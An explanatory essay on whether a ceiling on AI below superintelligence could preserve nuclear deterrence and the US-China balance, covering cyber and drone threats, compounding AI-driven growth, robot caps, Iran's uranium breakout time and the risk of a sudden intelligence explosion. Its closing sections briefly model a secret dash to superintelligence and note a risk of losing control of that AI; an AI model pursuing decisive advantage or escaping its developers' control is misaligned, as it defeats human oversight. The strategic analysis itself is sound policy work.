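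American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Some countries also have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, and AI would do little to make these more vulnerable. An attacker would probably need lasting access to several separate networks, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real networks, because the defender might detect the test and draw the same conclusion.

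Even a successful cyberattack on nuclear command and communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand, a system meant to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon adds that communications can usually be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons in a physical attack before communications were restored.

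AI has become much better at finding flaws in software. Pimpale cites Mythos, an Anthropic model, and thinks attackers could use the flaws such a model finds to confuse or delay a country's warning systems, though he considers it unlikely that anyone could take them over. An AI that can find flaws in software it can examine may not be able to get into an isolated military network whose design is secret. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the same flaws. Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

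Encryption is another possible weakness, because some orders have to travel by radio. An attacker who used AI to break the codes might read or forge those orders. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. If a random key is as long as the message and is never reused, no amount of computing can recover the message without the key. Progress in breaking mathematical codes would therefore be a smaller threat to a well-prepared nuclear force than to banks or email.

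Cyberattacks could make war less likely if both sides were good at them, since neither could be sure that its own weapons would work. Fearon is more worried about the case where only one side is good at them. A country that could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable its rival's communications might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least briefly.

### Cheap weapons in large numbers

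*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The ban would cover that AI, but it might well permit the weapons that concern Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They warn that small AI-steered drones and other autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and command posts very quickly.

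A country planning a drone attack would need factories to build the drones and a way to get them close to their targets. Ukraine did this on a small scale when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields. Bombers parked in the open are vulnerable to such attacks, but drones can't reach a submarine on patrol, and shelters, guards and frequent moves can protect aircraft and launchers. Building huge numbers of drones could take less time than building submarines, so defenders would need to start early.

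Fearon guesses that in a conventional war AI will help defenders more than attackers once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. The record so far is mixed. Drones helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, but they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country that used drones effectively before its rival did might seize some territory, but it would still be far from able to dictate terms to a nuclear power.

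### An army of engineers

Pimpale mainly argues that AI could make all these weapons much cheaper at once. He thinks detecting submarines and intercepting missiles have been possible but too expensive. In his scenario, by the mid-2030s AI does almost all simple office work and most programming, and one engineer directing AI agents can do the work of many. These AIs are "not necessarily superintelligent", so a ban might permit them. They could arrive well before the mid-2030s, since AI already does a great deal of programming.

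The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to counter each dollar spent by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side with missiles can always afford to add more. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would pass to the defence. A country could then attack first and rely on its interceptors to stop the rival's surviving missiles.

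That example needs the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, which would make interceptors cost as much as the missiles they stop. Even that may be too optimistic. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending goes on mental work. Research and development takes 28% to 48% and administration 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on producing and launching rockets, including welding, assembly and materials.

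If AI made all the research and administration free, these companies would still bear a third to half of their costs. A $10 million interceptor would cost about $3 million to $5 million, so missiles would remain cheaper. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to expect large savings in production. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover its research and testing costs from few sales. But a defence would need several interceptors for every missile, so interceptors would have to become considerably cheaper than missiles. Alternatively, a country could simply pay more if AI had enlarged its economy enough.

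AI also can't speed up a weapons project beyond the rate at which people build prototypes, run tests and report the results, as Pimpale acknowledges. A country then has to build factories, and its armed forces have to learn to use the weapons. Pimpale estimates that one with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike.

Its rival might struggle to replace major weapons in that time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI found a way to track these submarines, the United States couldn't redesign them within five years. It would have to rely on quicker measures such as decoys, longer patrols and more warheads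 on existing missiles.

Countries can build some military systems faster. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has greatly expanded its nuclear forces within a decade, adding three new fields of missile silos. Pimpale agrees that building more silos, submarines and launchers would work for a while, but he thinks the country with better AI would win in the end because it could develop each new response sooner and more cheaply.

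### Whether the lead would last

Much therefore depends on how long one country could stay ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that AI could bring a decisive advantage even in a fairly gradual "soft takeoff", in which it transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a technological lead of about 30 years was probably decisive during the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years might have the same effect, and leads of that size are common.

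He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose one country has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the country is a year ahead. If both then work ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks to discover 100 ideas. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas, which would be very hard if most of its progress came from research that anyone could read.

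Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but still thinks its conclusion could be true. He believes a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had doubted that a company could do this, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily. Christiano also expected this to take less time as progress accelerated.

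A shared ceiling would make such a lead harder to keep. Once one country reached the ceiling, the other could catch up, and both would then have equally good AI for designing weapons and countermeasures, without the gap that Pimpale's scenario needs. But two countries with equal AI could still have very different weapons. If one reached the ceiling two years before the other, it would have had two more years to build AI-designed satellites and interceptors, and Pimpale's lower estimate of the time needed to develop a disarming strike capability is two years.

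A low limit on AI training could also preserve one country's lead. Under MIRI's draft, the country with the best models when the treaty took effect might keep its advantage for decades, because its rival couldn't train new ones as good. Pimpale puts the American lead at about seven months, while Graylin estimates two to three. The lead might not matter much if neither country's models were good enough to transform weapons research. But if the models were good enough, the country behind would have a strong reason to refuse the treaty or cheat.

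*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* assumes that the United States builds superintelligence first and asks whether it could then overcome China's deterrent. The essay's answer is "Probably not", again largely because China has its own AI industry. China could use its AI to invent new ways to retaliate, and an American government that wasn't sure of success would hesitate, giving China more time. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, would be in greater danger. Its warheads might hold off an attack while its economy and armed forces became obsolete. If superintelligence probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, weaker AI should be even less likely to.

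### What a country could win without disarming its rival

Goldstein and Salib argue that the stakes of the AI race depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. If deterrence survives, the country that wins the race to AGI won't rule the world. If AGI threatens to break deterrence, countries will take dangerous steps to save it, whoever is ahead.

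Even in the safer case, the country with better AI could gain a lot. Governments don't usually threaten nuclear war over a distant ally or a disputed sea. America's nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that they would stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with much better conventional weapons could therefore win wars involving smaller states and their backers. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world.

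Taiwan would be the most dangerous case. Fearon thinks AI-guided missiles could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, although the United States could reduce the danger by moving and hiding its own missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes the opposite scenario, in which the United States builds up overwhelming conventional strength and uses it to push for Taiwan's independence. In either case, one government might discover too late that the other was willing to fight a nuclear war over the island.

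This leaves the two countries much to compete for below the line, but gives neither a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Salib's safer case would support the claim that neither side can win outright under a ban. But Fearon applies his argument to superintelligence too. If he is right, a ban would remove little of the military advantage at stake. A ban would ease the rivalry most if superintelligence could break deterrence but AI just below the line could not.

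### Acting on fear

Governments don't know which of these arguments is right and may act on the one that frightens them most. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. In the late 1970s, American officials overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and responded with new weapons.

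Tan's formula assumes that a state that waits is safe. If leaders instead see a 10% chance that waiting will end with a rival's attack, and expect that attack to be as damaging as retaliation, they will strike first for a smaller prize. With an 80% chance of a successful first strike, the prize that would justify attacking falls from about 26 to about 14. It falls because leaders are more afraid of the other side, even though their own weapons have not improved.

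*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how other countries might react if the United States seemed likely to get powerful AI well before they did. They might fear for their survival and risk nuclear war to prevent it. Pimpale expects countries to respond less drastically first, by building more warheads, giving themselves less time to decide, and planning to launch as soon as their sensors indicated an attack. They might also interfere with each other's satellites or attack a rival's AI and chip industries.

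Some of these steps would protect a deterrent but would also make an accident more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, in case drones killed the president. Other countries might build their own versions of the Dead Hand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that weaker states that are losing ground may be the most tempted to let AI make launch decisions, even though several governments have said they won't.

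Countries would probably notice a rival building thousands of interceptors, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the rival's AI had learned to pick out their launchers in satellite images the rival already had. Winter-Levy thinks such a breakthrough could go unseen, which might let a country gain an advantage before anyone responded. For the same reason, a country could fear a breakthrough that had never happened.

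Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals are capable of. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. A ceiling could slow AI development, as Brundage wants, while keeping both countries in the period Kreps describes for decades. Inspectors would then need to reassure each government about weapons built with the help of permitted AI, as well as about the size of the next model.

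## Could faster growth under the ceiling upset the balance of power?

A country can overtake its rival by growing faster for long enough, even without inventing a weapon. Britain and other early industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world this way, in what economists call the Great Divergence. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI with that episode and describes how the Trump administration is preparing for American dominance in AI. A country could still outgrow its rival under a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would limit how capable each AI may be, not how many AIs a country can run.

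### Why small differences would compound

Today, a company that buys more machines usually needs more workers to run them, and the supply of workers grows slowly. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of advanced AI, write that if machines can do the workers' jobs too, capital can "self-replicate", and output can grow as fast as machines build more machines.

Suppose a country has a million robots, and each produces enough in a year to pay for one more. If the country spends 60% of that output on new robots while 10% of the old ones wear out, its stock grows by 50% a year. A rival that starts with the same number but spends only 50% of its output on robots grows its stock by 40% a year. After ten years the first country has about twice as many robots as the second, although its AI is no better.

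Kokotajlo applies similar reasoning to Plan A in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks of AIs at the level of top human experts as an artificial population that doubles once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots. At first these AIs could do only desk jobs. Once there were enough robots for physical work and the artificial population had outgrown the human one, the whole economy would grow roughly as fast as that population.

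In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years ((2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3).

That result depends heavily on the growth rates being so high. In every row of this table, the leader grows half as fast again as its rival and both start at the same size:

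| Leader's yearly growth | Rival's yearly growth | Leader's relative size after ten years | Years until the leader is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% | 100% | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 40% | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 10% | 1.6 | 15.6 |
| 3% | 2% | 1.1 | 71 |

Alexander writes that a country with an economy nine times larger than its rival's could easily crush it. That seems too strong for two nuclear powers, since America's far larger economy doesn't let it dictate to Russia. A much larger economy would still let a country outspend its rival on armed forces, foreign aid and investment abroad, and perhaps build missile defences that are too expensive today.

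### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Alexander's example only works if one country grows faster than the other. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a head start might be enough to cause this. The essay assumes that AI and robots have automated both mental and physical work. A country can then use its output to build more AI and robots, which produce more output, so its growth rate rises as its economy gets bigger.

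Forethought represents this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output. If one country starts at 100 and another at 50, and k is set so that they initially grow at 5% and 2.5% a year, their outputs after ten years are 200 and 67. After 18 years they are 1,000 and 91, so a twofold lead has become elevenfold. Under the formula, the larger country's output becomes infinite in year 20, so the formula can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

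Countries that trade grow partly as one economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got the technology at the same time, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

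Forethought thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take America's to about 70%. A 25% share can't literally grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to other output by eight turns 1:3 into 8:3, which is a 73% share. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

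A leader that cut off trade would also hurt itself, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If every country lost the same share, the leader would keep its lead, and an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. But a country would lose more than its rivals if it relied more on foreign suppliers.

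Forethought finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, as Japan and China did during their years of rapid growth. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States. If an American AI taught workers in a German factory to build better robots, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

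The essay tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A ban on superintelligence alone, like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, would not forbid that. Plan A would make it harder by publishing the methods companies use to train their AIs.

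Forethought also considers the possibility that a country seizes unclaimed resources, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that dominated the solar system would dominate economically. Seizing them would make an existing lead permanent but wouldn't create one, unless a modest lead on Earth were enough to claim nearly everything.

### What each country would bring

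The United States has more computing power than China, and better models. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, puts the lead in models at perhaps eight months. It also lists American leads in launching cargo into orbit and building commercial jets. China's leads include electricity, batteries, solar panels, most metals, rare earths, machine tools, and industrial and humanoid robots.

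Chinese factories had more than 2 million industrial robots in 2024, according to BISI's *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, and the country accounted for 54% of world demand for them. Chinese robot makers' share of their home market rose from 47% to 57% in a year. Fortune (2025) also reported that China's economic planners want each province to develop AI around its own industries and resources instead of copying the others.

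The value of these strengths depends on what AI can do. Computing power matters most while AIs mainly do desk work. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. A country with more of those chips would have a larger artificial workforce.

Factories matter more once AI starts to transform physical production. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects this to begin with AI directing human workers, before robots replace them. A country with many factories and experienced workers could therefore benefit early, even if its robots weren't yet very good. This matters for China, which is betting on robots that "can't really do much yet" (Tobin and Wu, 2025, *Beijing warns robot makers about moving too fast*).

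A ceiling on model quality would shift the advantage towards the country that deploys AI better. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's gain from AI equals the quality of its models multiplied by how much it uses them. If America's quality is 1.2 and its use is 100, it gains 120. If China's quality is 1 and its use is 110, it gains 110. A ceiling at 1 would cut America's gain to 100 and put China ahead, even though China's quality and use had not changed.

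Falling prices would reinforce this effect. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. If that continued under a ceiling, permitted AI would soon be cheap everywhere, and shortages of electricity, robots or skilled managers would do more to hold a country back. MIRI's draft treaty would slow this fall in cost by restricting efficiency research.

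The two governments would therefore have reasons to want the line in different places. Washington could prefer a high line, which would let it benefit from its better models for longer, and loose limits on chips. Beijing could prefer loose limits on robots and, if it had caught up by then, a lower line.

Plan A tries to balance these interests. Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms by publishing them but would lock in some of its lead in computing power. He leaves the exact split to bargaining. One commentator quoted in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a round-up of responses, predicts that China might accept equality in AI but would reject any agreement that made American superiority permanent. If Washington insisted on staying ahead, there might be no deal both could accept.

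The critique of Plan A expresses doubt that China would feel any need for such a deal, because it isn't clear that China is falling behind. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want an agreement but the United States would have more. The two sides might therefore find it easiest to agree on a line when neither is confident of winning the contest below it.

### Limiting growth itself

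In the AI Futures Project's scenario, growth becomes so fast that governments limit the number of machines as well as their capabilities to keep the two economies in balance. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review that quotes the scenario at length, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year.

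In the scenario, companies need a permit for each robot and for computing power, and they can trade the permits. Companies that expect to earn the most from another robot will pay the most for a permit, while the total stays within the national cap. In 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A robot permit costs about $200,000, so 80 million would bring in $16 trillion if the government sold them all at that price. The proceeds fund payments to citizens.

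Kokotajlo says the permits hold economic growth to about one doubling a year, though he adds that this limit isn't one of Plan A's core principles. Including it is still an important concession to the claim that faster growth could concentrate power. Plan A expects that countries which had agreed to stop short of superintelligence would still have to negotiate over how quickly each could expand.

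A common limit on growth would also preserve any proportional lead one country had when the limit began. Suppose one country had 2 million robots and the other 400,000, and both multiplied their stocks by four every year. After five years they would have about 2 billion and 410 million. The ratio would still be five to one, but the gap would have grown from 1.6 million robots to 1.6 billion.

*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The United States would object to quotas based on existing numbers because China has more robots. Quotas based on population would reduce China's lead but still give it about four times America's allowance, because it has about four times as many people. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

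Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as a robot. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* concedes, in a list of questions for further research, that robots have no natural measure of performance like a chip's operations per second. If the cap counted machines, manufacturers could build fewer but stronger and faster ones, much as navies built cruisers up to the size limit. Companies would also have a strong incentive to cheat, because at the scenario's prices each robot they hid from inspectors would save them $200,000.

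The cap would restrain the leader, but it wouldn't help a rival that couldn't grow that fast. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every year while the other grew by 80%, the first would be 2.9 times the size of the second after ten years. Even with the limits, world output in the scenario grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a reader who quoted it in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. That works out at about 70% a year.

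### Would the balance shift slowly enough to bargain over?

Large shifts in economic power needn't lead to war. At market exchange rates, China's economy grew from about 6% of America's size in 1990 to about 70% in 2020. That shift was larger than the one in Alexander's example, but it took 30 years. The two governments had time to argue about tariffs, technology and investment, and trade made both countries richer. In Alexander's example, even the slower country's economy grows a thousandfold in ten years, so it would have a lot to lose by going to war.

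Most economists expect AI to change growth much less than Plan A assumes. The AI Futures Project itself puts the present trend at about 3% a year, so AI has not yet caused anything like the growth explosion in the scenario. Oxford Economics forecasts average world growth of close to 3% in the 2030s even in its "AI Breakthrough" case, compared with 2.4% in its baseline. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites several studies that put AI's contribution to productivity growth at around 1.5 percentage points a year. In its own extreme scenario, output is 32% higher by 2030. If one country got all of that gain and its rival got none, the economic balance between them would shift by about a third.

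This disagreement is about how much a given level of AI would speed up growth, as well as how capable AI will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists considered a scenario in which AI matched highly competent chief executives and robots could do every task in autonomous factories. They gave a 14% chance that this scenario would best match the world in 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% in the overall forecast. That extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects similar machines to double output every year.

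AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Plan A's forecast is higher still, and the AI Futures Project calls its economic model "relatively scrappy". *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the plan but guesses that growth would be 30% to 60% a year, with weaker restrictions than those in the scenario.

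However, slow growth today is only weak evidence against explosive growth later. Suppose that fully automated production makes up 1% of an economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2%. The whole economy grows by 3% in the first year, which looks ordinary, but by 24% in the sixth. Official statistics might therefore give governments only a few years' warning.

Fast growth would also make bargaining harder. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which argues that a rising country can't bind its future self, so a declining one can't trust its promises and may prefer to fight while it still can. If one country grows by 3% a year and the other by 2%, the slower one's relative size falls by about 1% a year, so it loses little by waiting to see whether its rival keeps its word. At 150% and 100%, it falls by a fifth every year. The naval powers took eight years to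 extend their limits from battleships to cruisers. After eight years at those rates, the faster-growing economy would be about six times the size of its rival's if the two had started equal.

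## How short is the step from just below the line to above it?

A country losing ground under a ceiling might try to recover by crossing it. Its rival would have less to fear if crossing took years rather than days. Arms-control experts use the term "breakout time" for the time a party needs to get from its permitted position to the forbidden capability. They apply it mostly to uranium enrichment, where a country can do most of the work for a bomb without enriching beyond the level a power station needs.

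### How far 5% enrichment goes

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 93%. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas, which pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards.

Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If no uranium-235 were lost, centrifuges would have to remove 860 uranium-238 atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, another 128 to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 93%.

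Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, and xf, xp and xt are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The work required is

W = P × V(xp) + T × V(xt) − F × V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

Enrichment doesn't destroy uranium-235, so F / P must equal (xp − xt) / (xf − xt). The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, assumes that the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% then takes 7.29 SWU, and producing a kilogram enriched to 93% takes 202 SWU.

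Enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the total work needed to reach 93%. Making one kilogram at 93% requires 19.7 kilograms at 5%, which take about 144 SWU to produce. The table applies the formula to 25 kilograms of 93% uranium, roughly enough for one bomb of the more efficient implosion type. The last column assumes a capacity of 60,000 SWU a year, the low end of the range Holdren gives for Iran before June 2025.

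| Starting material | Amount needed | Work already done | Work left (SWU) | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 5,800 kg | 0% | 5,040 | 31 days |
| 5% | 490 kg | 71% | 1,450 | 9 days |
| 20% | 118 kg | 90% | 490 | 3 days |
| 60% | 39 kg | 97% | 130 | 19 hours |

The times are theoretical minimums, because they leave out rearranging the centrifuges. Even so, a country with a stock of 60% uranium is far closer to a bomb than one might guess from the percentage. It could also use the 60% material without enriching it further. Holdren reports that this would cut the yield of a simple implosion bomb to about a quarter, or require a much heavier bomb for the same yield.

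### The one-year margin in the Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers based its limits on breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), they wanted breakout at Iran's declared sites to take at least a year, and to keep it that long for at least ten years. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to 3.67%. The deal also limited how many centrifuges Iran could run and, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, restricted the manufacture and testing of more advanced models.

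A limit of 3.67% would have achieved little by itself, since enriching uranium to that level takes about 64% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The limit on quantity mattered more. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, enough for only 7 kilograms of weapons-grade material. To make 25 kilograms, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium and do about 4,100 SWU of further enrichment. Limiting its capacity to about 4,100 SWU a year would therefore have kept breakout time near a year.

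Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019. By March 2022 American officials thought Iran could make enough material for a bomb in as little as a week. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week". Returning to the deal would no longer have restored the full year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges and would keep that knowledge.

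These estimates covered only the uranium, which Iran would then have had to turn into a working weapon. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) reports that American intelligence put the whole process at three to six months. The estimates also left out any secret plants, although the US government had judged Iran more likely to use those than the sites inspectors were watching.

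### Attacked before it had a bomb

In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The United States soon joined in and bombed Iran's underground enrichment plants. Iran had far exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but it had no bomb, and American intelligence agencies had said earlier that year that it wasn't building one.

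Iran expected its short breakout time to protect it, but it did not, as Brewer (2026) describes in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*. In early 2024, Iranian officials boasted that being able to build a bomb was already a deterrent. That April, after Iran and Israel began attacking each other directly, Iranian officials openly threatened to build one if Israel struck their nuclear sites. Later that year, Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in the region, and destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iranian officials made fewer threats, but their scientists quietly continued research that would shorten the path to a weapon. American and Israeli intelligence noticed the research, which became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack.

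Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as it got closer to a bomb. But a short breakout time alone wasn't enough to bring on an attack. Iran had been within about a week of having the material for a bomb since at least 2022, and Israel attacked only once Iran's other defences were weak and an American president was willing to approve. Israel's intelligence was also good enough that it could expect to detect an Iranian dash for a bomb in time to stop it.

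The attack lengthened the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb from 3–6 months to 9–12 months. It also left other governments able to see much less of the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) reports that inspectors haven't been able to visit the bombed sites since. The IAEA believes about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% are still in the country, which Holdren calculates could make 11 to 14 bombs after further enrichment.

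The United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026. In a June memorandum, Iran promised not to develop nuclear weapons. The memorandum also called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The fighting has continued on a smaller scale. In September, 23 of the 35 members of the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such report in 20 years. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026). In November, Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

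### From a year to a day

A ceiling on AI could also leave both countries with most of the work toward superintelligence done. Tom Davidson makes this argument about Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), comparing the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

Plan A would hold back better AI software from about 2030 while letting companies keep building data centres. Most of the growth in AI capability would then come from more computing power. This helps safety, because large models that reason in readable text are easier to check than smaller, more efficient ones that don't. But if the deal collapsed, somebody could use all that computing power to automate AI research very quickly.

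In the supplement to Plan A, the world's stock of computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. Davidson assumes one more year at that rate and then slower growth, which multiplies the stock by roughly 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, the two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it about 25 times faster, and the four by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster (5^4 = 625).

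An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure depends heavily on how fast data centres grow after 2034. The supplement estimates growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and over six years that range alone puts the 2040 figure anywhere from about 5 to 37 hours.

Davidson points out that Plan A would build up an overhang of methods as well as of unused computing power. Companies could keep researching new algorithms if they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal would still know the published algorithms and could start using the banned ones almost at once. At the historical rate of improvement, about threefold a year, five years of banned methods would have the same effect as a 243-fold increase in computing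 power. Plan A's limits on research should make the true figure smaller.

More and more companies and countries would also become able to start an explosion. If the world's computing power grew 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, a company or country with one ten-thousandth of it in 2040 would have as much as the whole world had in 2030.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could pass the training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, but the result would be no better than models that many companies had in 2025. A country that broke the limit this way would still be a long way from superintelligence, so its rival would have time to respond. Plan A's ceiling, by contrast, is just below the most dangerous step, so a country that crossed it might have almost nothing left to do to reach superintelligence.

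### Why each side might dash first

Davidson argues that if one project secretly completed an intelligence explosion within a week, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone reacted. A government that feared this would be tempted to go first. The table gives illustrative payoffs for the United States and China when each can either hold at the ceiling or dash for superintelligence. Each cell lists the US payoff first.

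| | China holds | China dashes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds** | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| **United States dashes** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, in which each side does better by matching the other's choice to hold or dash. A lone dash is worth 6 rather than 8 because the winner would risk losing control of its own AI.

If the rival holds with probability q, holding is worth 8q on average and dashing is worth 6q + 3(1 − q), so holding is better only when q is above 60%.

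Governments need much less trust in each other when breakout time is longer. Suppose a government that holds has a chance d of noticing a dash early enough to join it, in which case both get 3. Holding is then better whenever q is above 0.6 × (1 − d). A government with a 90% chance of noticing in time needs to be only 6% confident that its rival will hold, while one with a 50% chance needs to be 30% confident. As breakout time shrinks from months to hours, d falls towards zero unless monitoring speeds up at the same pace. Davidson thinks that detecting a violation within several days could be too slow.

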